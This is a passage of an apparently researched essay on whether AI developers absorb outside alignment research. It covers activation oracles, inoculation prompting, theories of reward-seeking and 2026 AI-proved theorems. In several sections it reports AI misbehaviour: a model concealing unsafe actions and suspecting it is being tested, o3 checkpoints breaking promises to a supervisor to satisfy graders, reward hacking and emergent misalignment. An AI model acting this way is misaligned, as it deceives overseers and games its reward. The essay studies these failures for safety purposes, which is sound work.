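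This is a clearer answer than ARC had before, but it is untested. Christiano thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do for trained networks. Until then, a developer has to rely on judgement about whether the approach can work.

### Whether a developer should wait

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argued that many of those methods could fail together. For example, better ways to detect a misaligned model would not help much if nobody knew how to fix it.

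He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. This estimate depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. This second assumption would have to hold for an algorithm to explain a model while it is being trained.

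If these estimates are independent, there is a 2 to 3% chance that a developer will both need ARC's theory and be able to get it. Christiano thought that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considered that a lot for one organisation, but he was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this.

Given these numbers, a developer could reasonably decide to wait. ARC publishes its main results and code, so the developer could read them once the theory worked and perhaps hire some of the people behind it. If Christiano is right, there is a 90% chance that the theory won't reach its main goals in time, in which case theorists who kept up with it could have done something more useful. He also thinks there is a good chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

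Waiting could lead to lockout, though a developer would probably notice a major success. If ARC's estimates clearly beat sampling on a large trained model, experimentalists could see that from the results without following the proof. Patel reports that Christiano is on OpenAI's board while also running ARC, so OpenAI is especially unlikely to miss such a success, though he would be judging his own organisation's work.

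Smaller advances would be easier to miss. A method that worked on a trained two-layer network might look like a toy to most engineers, while a specialist might recognise it as the inductive step ARC had been looking for. The former ARC theorist also thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful practical technique even if the main plan failed. A developer that waited for the whole theory to work could overlook such a technique.

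Catching up would be the bigger problem. Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, people will probably have months or years, not decades, to find another approach, and that immediate threats will take up much of their attention. In that time, a developer would have to find people who understood ARC's theory, teach them its own training system and perhaps start a new training run with the explaining algorithm built in. Other developers would be trying to hire the same few people. AI might speed up the learning, but Christiano doubts that people could quickly understand AI's solutions in an unfamiliar field well enough to trust them.

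So it makes sense for a developer to wait before building a large team around ARC's theory, but having nobody who follows it is harder to justify. One or two theorists would cost little compared with training a frontier model. They might not be enough, given how much trouble ARC's own employee had, but they could tell ARC when its assumptions don't match how the developer trains models, which would make later results easier to use. They could also find out which records of a training run the explaining algorithm is likely to need, and ask the developer to stop deleting them.

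## Activation oracles, outside work used by a developer within months

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about what is going on inside another model. Like ARC's estimators, it is meant to reveal things that ordinary testing misses, but it already gives some useful answers about trained models. Anthropic was using a variant to examine a new model about two months after the paper on activation oracles appeared. Anthropic appears to have absorbed this outside safety research quickly and to have needed only experimentalists to do it.

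### How an activation oracle works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute its next word. Activations contain a lot of information about what the model has picked up from the text, but people can't read them directly. Most earlier tools for interpreting activations had to be adapted to each new problem.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained versions of four language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. To use an oracle, an auditor runs the model she is studying on some text and copies an activation, v. She then writes a question for the oracle that contains a placeholder symbol. The oracle has its own activation at that symbol, h, and she adds v to it after scaling v to the same length:

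h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers the question much as if v were one of the words in it.

The training data came from three tasks. In the first, the oracle answered questions about the instructions another model had received, such as what tone to take. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The three tasks provided about a million examples, and training an oracle for a small open model took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

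Karvonen and his colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, the models had learned to give hints for a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, the models followed hidden instructions. The oracle did only a little better than earlier methods of this kind (59% against 52%), and cleverly worded prompts did better than the oracle. Overall, the oracles matched or beat the best known method on three of four tasks, although their training included no activations from models with secrets.

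An auditor could not declare a model safe using a tool that is right 21% of the time. The oracles often give wrong answers and were not trained to flag uncertain ones.

### From the paper to the release tests

The paper came out in December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, described a tool based on "our work in Karvonen et al." The tool wrote a free-form description of each activation instead of answering questions.

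An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a Russian speaker well before it replied. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

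Anthropic used the tool again on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model came out in April, less than four months after the paper. The tool's readings suggested that early versions of the model sometimes registered that an action was unsafe or against the rules while taking it. In rare cases, they suggested that the model was also trying to hide what it had done. Anthropic did not observe this concealment in the final version. There were also signs that the model suspected it was being tested, mostly when it had not said so.

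By April, Anthropic had renamed the tool an "activation verbalizer" because its training differed from that of the published oracles. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error, which is the squared distance between the original activation v and the rebuilt one:

error = ‖v − rebuilt v‖²

An activation is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out something important. This method doesn't require questions with known answers, which are hard to find when nobody knows what an activation contains.

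Anthropic adopted the tool before anyone had settled how useful it was. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

A later test, reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers collected unexpected things that models did in ordinary use, such as making a coding mistake, and asked AI agents to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents with an activation oracle or Anthropic's later tool predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The researchers noted that the tools might work better on the subtler behaviour that system cards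 deal with, but concluded that a tool's apparent explanation of why a model did something is only suggestive evidence.

### Who brought the method into Anthropic

The forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* treats this history as good news for researchers who don't work for AI developers. It traces the oracles to MATS, a fellowship programme for new alignment researchers, and to mentorship by Owain Evans of Truthful AI, an outside research group. It concludes that the right technique might reach the most advanced models within weeks of publication.

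The post leaves out how much Anthropic's own staff contributed. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked there. Samuel Marks supervised the project jointly with Evans, and Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong ran all the experiments on a Claude model, whose weights are not public. The remaining authors were at MATS, Truthful AI and three universities. The lead author, Adam Karvonen, did the work as a MATS fellow, and Coefficient Giving funded Evans and a colleague.

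The developer relied on insiders as gatekeepers to absorb this outside work, and those insiders had also helped create the method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong went on to lead the work on Anthropic's later tool. Marks also co-wrote the paper on that tool and worked on the August test with Karvonen, who had by then become an Anthropic Fellow.

Anthropic's researchers knew about the method before the paper existed, so the two months between publication and use are weak evidence of how quickly a developer could learn it from the paper. The oracles also extended LatentQA, a method that Pan and others published in 2024, more than a year before the idea reached a system card.

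Anthropic's later tool did not come only from the oracle paper. Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues wrote that he invented its training method while he was an Anthropic Fellow, and that two other researchers had independently proposed something similar in 2023. Another researcher, Chalnev, developed a closely related method at about the same time. Anthropic might have built such a tool even without the December paper.

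People who started from the public release had more trouble. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and made things up when pressed for details. Some apparent successes came from the oracles reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposed better training data and other changes, but predicted that the largest gains would come from a better basic training task.

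Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues had similar problems with question-answering oracles they trained themselves. Those oracles also gave confident but made-up answers, and rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in the method. Using the oracles well might also take know-how that the published code does not contain, but more experienced users would not necessarily get much better answers.

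OpenAI and Google DeepMind would provide a better test of whether a developer can absorb this kind of work just by reading it, since none of the oracle paper's authors worked at either. If one of them began using oracles in its release tests after reading the paper, without hiring an author, that would show that a developer can.

### Emergent misalignment and a remedy for it

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, including Evans, found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may become more likely to express anti-human views. Later work found the same effect in models trained on examples of cheating at tasks.

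The finding gave developers a reason to worry about small faults in training. In one training episode for Mythos Preview, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The result was acceptable, but the model's activations suggested guilt. Anthropic noted that rewarding a model for something it registers as wrong could in principle make it worse in other ways, citing emergent misalignment as an example.

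Two groups published the same remedy, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. When the model is later used without the instruction, the behaviour mostly disappears. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

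Tan and his colleagues suggested that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model can fit the examples without changing how it answers everyone else. To prevent emergent misalignment, they told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the misalignment on three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow task.

Nobody who wrote that paper listed a developer as their employer. They could still run experiments on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, because OpenAI sold a service for training it further. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) came from the other group, which included two Anthropic employees, one of them Marks, and whose lead authors were Anthropic Fellows. They used the method to stop models from learning to write code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They also found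 that choosing an instruction takes little compute, because they could test before training which one most reliably produces the bad behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers were therefore testing a remedy in the same year as the discovery. This shows that they took up the research, but not that Anthropic used the remedy to train a released model. Wichers and colleagues had tested the remedy only on models trained to copy examples, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

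The remedy was also less complete than it first appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could still behave badly under some system prompts, including harmless ones. Tan and his colleagues had already noticed something similar and could not fully explain it. A developer that adopted the method after running only the standard tests could have missed this problem. But researchers found it by running more experiments, not by proving a theorem.

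### Why this work spread quickly

Activation oracles and inoculation prompting shared several features that make knowledge easy to absorb. The results were measurements, so a sceptical reader could repeat them. Karvonen and colleagues released their code, trained oracles and a demonstration. Anthropic said that using an oracle was almost as simple as talking to a chatbot. An engineer could add an inoculation prompt to a dataset in minutes.

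The work also addressed problems developers already had. Anthropic was examining each new model before release, and its models increasingly suspected they were being tested, so a tool that might reveal this suspicion was immediately useful. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the knowledge was well targeted, partly because some of its future users had helped plan the research.

All this suggests that β, the difficulty of learning, was low, but a developer with a lot of relevant research of its own can learn quickly even when β is high. In the simplified model used earlier, a developer can use a fraction M/(M + β) of outside work, where M is its own research. It can use 91% with either 20 researcher-years of its own and β = 2, or 200 researcher-years and β = 20. Anthropic had spent years developing tools for reading activations, so its experience may explain its speed as much as the ease of the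 method does.

Still, there is a good argument that experimentalists are enough for this kind of work. They can recognise a useful result, reproduce it, adapt it to their own models and find out where it fails. Neither activation oracles nor inoculation prompting seems to have needed a theorist at any of these steps. A developer that mainly wants to keep up with outside experiments has little reason to hire a complexity theorist.

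The argument does not extend easily to proofs and definitions. Experimentalists could check an oracle's answer because they had chosen the secret word themselves. They have no such check on a theorem about systems more capable than any that exist, so they must judge whether its assumptions are likely to hold. Experimentalists can work well with some definitions, such as the one in Karvonen and colleagues' August test, which counted an explanation as good if it helped predict what a model would do when the prompt changed. That definition came with a way to measure it, which many definitions in alignment theory still lack.

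The slow uptake of ARC's theory also does not show whether developers need in-house theorists, since ARC has no finished method for a developer to use. The uptake of activation oracles suggests that a developer easily absorbs research of the kind its own staff already do, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect. If the same is true of theory, a developer would need people who work on theory. This analogy draws on one company and a few closely connected projects, so it only weakly supports hiring theorists, but it does mean that the oracles' success is not evidence against hiring them.

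Experiments may also be easier to pass on because they are easier to summarise. The forum post reports that Evans looks for results clear enough to state in a sentence or two with few caveats. A busy engineer can act on a result like that. A summary of prover-estimator debate that short would have to leave out most of its stability assumptions, and without them a developer could not tell whether the guarantee applied to its models.

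## Alignment theorists inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

If a developer most easily absorbs the kind of research its own staff do, the number of alignment theorists it employs matters. No developer appears to publish that number. The total number of safety staff would be a very loose upper limit, because it includes people who write usage policies, build filters against misuse and test whether models can help with cyberattacks.

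In its 2025 review, Arb Research named 17 people at OpenAI, 29 at Google DeepMind and 23 at Anthropic as examples of those who work on safety, though the lists are incomplete. Judging by their publications, perhaps one or two of those named at OpenAI and up to five at each of the others work mainly on theory, but this is only a guess.

Google DeepMind seems to do the most mathematical work. Its staff include Jonah Brown-Cohen, who co-wrote much of the theory of debate, and Tom Everitt, who uses causal models to study what AI systems have an incentive to do. In 2025, Everitt and his colleague Jonathan Richens helped prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

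Anthropic employs the philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein. Much of this kind of work is conceptual, which counts as theory here even without theorems. At OpenAI, the most obvious theorist is Boaz Barak, a computer scientist known for work in complexity theory and cryptography. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only Barak's personal views. It listed OpenAI teams for interpretability, robustness and safety oversight, among others, but none with "theory" in its name.

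A handful of theorists may be enough to notice important outside work and explain it to colleagues. They probably can't cover all of alignment theory, since someone who can judge a proof about debate may know little about ARC's estimators.

### A theory of which traits spread in training

Some developers' employees also do theory with outsiders. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has seven authors. Four work at Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the other three work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

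The project is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can make a model's traits more or less common. For example, the model may start to check its work more often, or to think about what the automated grader will reward. Researchers have mostly argued about the causes in words rather than mathematically. The Apollo team and their co-authors devised a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the training pressures behind such changes, and tested it on several training set-ups.

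A separate paper from the month before, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation to the same question. Biologists use this equation to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, with reward in the place of reproductive success, it is

change in how common a trait is = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward than those that don't.

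Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. It succeeds in 75% of those attempts and 50% of the rest, or 55% overall. The covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.55 gives an increase of about 0.07. After one round of training, the model would therefore think about the grader in about 27% of its attempts. A starting share of 1% would rise to only about 1.5%, and a share of zero would not rise at all, because training can't strengthen something the model never does.

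In simulations of a very simple model, the Price equation closely tracked changes in how common a trait was, though training a real model does not follow the equation exactly. The researchers used the same reward function in every simulation and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. A trait could therefore spread just because good answers tended to have it.

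The Apollo team's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader will reward and do that.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one kind of coding task, the model can score well by learning tricks that work only on that kind. If the developer spreads them over 100 kinds of task, the model gets only about 100 attempts to learn the tricks for each kind, but all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of asking what the grader will reward.

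*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggested the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough. The rarer it was initially, the more varied training had to be, roughly following a power law.

A developer with no one who follows theory could miss this kind of result. When a model learns the wrong lesson from its training, the standard remedy is to train it on more varied examples. If the prediction is right, that remedy could make reward-seeking more likely.

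### The experiment on reward-seeking

Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI had already looked for reward-seeking in real models. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders.

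The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Teaching a model only what the grader rewards would have been less informative, because the model might have assumed that its users and developers wanted the same thing.

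In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The researchers compared how often each copy broke the promise:

grader gap = rate if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

They ran this test on checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior more as training went on. This is consistent with the theory but does not test its prediction about variety.

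The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters, but an outsider can't easily find out because o3's checkpoints are not public.

Six of the experiment's eight authors worked at Apollo and two at OpenAI. Alexander Meinke, one of the Apollo authors, also worked on the December theory. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team wrote that OpenAI was still working with Apollo on this research.

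This is similar to the joint authorship between drug companies and publicly funded scientists. Apollo's researchers got to study a frontier model during training, and two OpenAI employees learned the method by helping to develop it. The theory paper is weaker evidence of absorption, because it had only one author from each developer, whose contribution could have been anything from a proof to advice. According to a note on the paper, its research agenda and broader judgements are those of the Apollo authors alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not accept its view of the risks, let alone plan to change their training.

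### The two teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI still does alignment research, but it has dissolved two teams with "alignment" in their names. It set up the first, Superalignment, in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

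Superalignment mostly used experiments to study a problem that also interests theorists. In its best-known experiment, a model at about the level of GPT-2 labelled training examples for GPT-4. Although the labels were often wrong, GPT-4 learned from them and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This suggested that a weak supervisor can sometimes train a stronger model well, but it did not prove when the method would work.

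Leike and some of his colleagues moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Others stayed, including Leo Gao, whom Arb Research listed at OpenAI in 2025. Arb found no named successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI still had a team called Alignment and was planning another to study misalignment.

The second team, Mission Alignment, probably did little theory, because its purpose had more to do with the company's aims than with how a model learns. Lü (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, wrote that OpenAI formed it in September 2024 to keep its technology in line with its mission of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 and said its members were still doing similar work. According to Lü, the team's head, Joshua Achiam, moved to a largely honorary post and lost his power to review new products before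 launch. In July he announced he was leaving.

Also that month, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was preparing to leave (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

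This looks more like repeated reorganisation than lockout. OpenAI employees were still co-writing alignment research with outsiders in 2026, so the company could evidently recognise and use at least some of it.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI is locked out of theory. The three people who wrote the original debate proposal had all left by 2021, well before either team existed. If OpenAI has lost its ability to judge theory, the loss probably began then, and dissolving a mostly experimental team in 2024 would have added little. Barak's presence and Christiano's place on the board both count against complete lockout, though neither shows that a theorem would reach the people who train models.

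Reorganisation can still affect how much outside work a developer absorbs. Lü reports that OpenAI has moved safety staff from separate teams into its product groups. Cohen and Levinthal would probably see an advantage in this, since it brings experts closer to the company's own problems. But a theorist in a group that is about to release a model may struggle to find a month to read a difficult proof.

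In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that the company had room for research without a commercial use even as its business grew. He thought that staying insulated from commercial pressure had probably become harder. If so, OpenAI could lose some of its ability to use outside theory even if it kept all its theorists, because they would have less time to keep up with that work.

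When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the field lost less than OpenAI did, because his expertise stayed inside a frontier developer. But he would have had to learn how Anthropic trained its models, and OpenAI would have had to replace someone who knew its training methods.

### What outsiders can't see

Outside theorists also need knowledge from developers, because they can't aim their work at a problem they have never heard of.

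Developers do not publish all their safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work remained unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a MATS fellow, collects his account and several others. Leo Gao said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work on several projects. A former member of the technical staff said Superalignment had mostly been free to publish.

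Review before publication also affects which research gets done. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects if they didn't expect permission to publish the results. If a project was avoided for this reason, outsiders would never learn of the problem it would have addressed, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI would study it either.

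The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategic. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the MATS fellow that staff were generally very free to publish, but teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous, and the policies may have changed since. OpenAI has also published unflattering results. It reported on its blog that, in the reward-seeking experiment, a version of one of its models broke promises in order to satisfy a grader.

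A theorist who lacks even a few facts can badly misjudge a developer's real problem. In the example with the Price equation, the trait spread much faster if it was already fairly common. To tell whether a developer should worry, an outsider with the right equation would still need to know how often the developer's models think about their graders early in training, how much doing so helps the models and how varied the training tasks are. The developer could measure all of this, but may have no employee who knows that a theorist would want it.

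Outsiders also have to guess what developers are already working on. The MATS fellow pointed out that outsiders may repeat unpublished work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a developer is dealing with it. Outside funders have the same difficulty when choosing which theory to fund.

A public description of a problem can give outside researchers much of what they need to work on it. Developers' reports on their models have described reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Only one of the seven authors worked at a developer, Anthropic. Their method confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors,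 so someone at a developer would have to find out whether it works on a large one.

### Why developers keep safety research to themselves

Many of the reasons for withholding research are good. A working method for getting round a model's safeguards could help criminals. Some safety research would also help competitors build more capable models. And publishing research about AI systems misbehaving could make models trained on it more likely to misbehave.

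Developers may also leave research unpublished for more mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and a small improvement to a filter may not seem worth one. The MATS fellow thought that explanations like these probably covered most unpublished safety research, but also suspected commercial motives. A developer might want to be the only one with a reputation for safety, or to be ready for stricter laws before its rivals. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. The evidence for these motives at AI developers is mostly anecdotal. The fellow found clearer evidence in a study of self-driving car companies, where interviewees treated safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive advantage.

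Few of these reasons apply to a theorem about an idealised system, because criminals could not use it and competitors would gain very little from it. The link between the theorem and the developer's own training is sensitive, since explaining why an assumption holds may reveal how the company trains its models. A developer might therefore publish the mathematics but withhold its connection to training, even though that information would help outsiders choose which mathematics to do next.

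Secrecy could improve developers' absorptive capacity, because each needs its own safety team if it can't read the others' safety research. The MATS fellow suggested that such a team would understand the work more deeply and put it into practice better. But under Cohen and Levinthal's model, secrecy could also reduce absorptive capacity, because a developer has less reason to employ people who can absorb outside research if others publish less of it.

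Developers can share more without publishing everything. Outside researchers can work with them under confidentiality agreements, and staff can post short notes on early results instead of full papers. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer.

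A few measurements might be enough for theorists. Højmark and colleagues reported that two o3 checkpoints openly reasoned about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. A theorist could use similar figures from ordinary training to estimate how quickly this behavior would spread, and OpenAI could publish them without revealing any training tasks.

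## AI systems that prove theorems and read papers

A developer could have its own models, rather than its staff, read outside theory. In autumn 2026, such models proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. If they can also read and extend alignment theory, a developer might not need theorists.

Cohen and Levinthal's argument does not apply to outside knowledge that takes no specialised expertise to use. A good enough model would supply the expertise needed to use alignment theory, so a developer might not need in-house theorists for that purpose.

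In the hard field (β = 20) of the simplified model used earlier, a developer with 20 researcher-years of its own theory can use 30 of the 60 researcher-years that outsiders have produced, while a developer with none can use none of them. Suppose AI lets any developer use 90% of outside theory without doing research, so that in-house research helps only with the other 10%. The developer without theorists could then use 54 researcher-years and the one with theorists 57. The amount of outside theory that a developer gains access to by doing its own research would fall from 30 researcher-years to 3.

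The 90% is invented, but the mathematics of 2026 gives some idea of which parts of a theorist's work models can take over.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

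The work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). By Alpöge's account, he immediately recognised OpenAI's argument as a version of a method that Stepanov had used on an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. The argument lacked an important ingredient of Stepanov's method, one that is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. Since he was a student, Alpöge had been learning tools that might help with the problem. He knew of a simple setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem.

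Claude did much of the rest. For example, it suggested a very long chain of constructions to make up for the missing ingredient, in an area of mathematics that Alpöge says he has not mastered. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, the proof-checking language that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had used for debate. The proof was 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

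Lean's users certified the proof the next day, as described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had vetted its wording. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the main theorems assume no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

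Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with three AI tools. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them, and it is still a draft. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof, written with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original.

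The proof also gives ARC's number theory example the support it lacked, but the example was only an illustration, so ARC is no closer to explaining a trained network.

### Two proofs in complexity theory

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This is a result in complexity theory, which the theorems about debate also come from, so it is better evidence of how models might handle alignment theory than results in number theory are.

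The conjecture is about two quantities that can be computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Larger grids give many more terms. There is a fast way to compute the determinant anyway, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of additions and multiplications that Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary for a grid with n rows. For some constant c, it is at least

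exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

People did less here than Alpöge had done for the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Zhang (2026), a reporter for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, wrote that OpenAI's proof followed about four hours later and differed from Anthropic's in some key points. So more than one developer has models that can produce such proofs, and guidance like Alpöge's may soon be unnecessary for many problems.

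### Which steps of absorption AI can do

Models have advanced further in assimilation than in the other two steps of absorption. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof followed an account three mathematicians had published in 1995. To put such an account into Lean, a model has to fill in every step left to the reader.

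A developer could use the same ability on a proof about debate by having a model check the proof, find the assumptions it most depends on and try to weaken them. These steps are much of what assimilating a theorem involves, though a model can't read what theorists know but never wrote down.

There is less evidence that models can recognise the value of a result. Everyone already knew that the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP were important, so work on them doesn't show this ability. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and it was Alpöge who saw how one of the company's arguments could help with the Riemann hypothesis.

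An earlier case is more mixed. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a different new result while trying. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Claude could tell that the result was worth writing up, but Anthropic still used two of its own mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, to work out how it related to earlier research.

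Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can pick out the few alignment theory papers each year that a developer should act on. A developer could still have a model read every new paper in the field, which would cost very little and reduce the risk of lockout. But the model might flag fifty papers, and someone would have to decide which deserved a researcher's time.

Application is harder to judge from these results, because none of them required a developer to change how it trains or tests its models. A model would have to make such changes inside the developer's own systems, where no proof checker would catch its mistakes.

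Turning a theorem into a safety test would probably take several research tasks. If it took five, and AI agents had an even chance of completing each one without help, they would complete all five only about 3% of the time. They would do much better if someone noticed each failure and had them try again. An experimentalist can notice when the code crashes, but only someone who knows what the theorem requires is likely to notice when the code runs smoothly but tests the wrong thing.

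This example also assumes that someone has already decided that a theorem is worth turning into a test, and has chosen and defined the tasks.

### What a proof checker does not check

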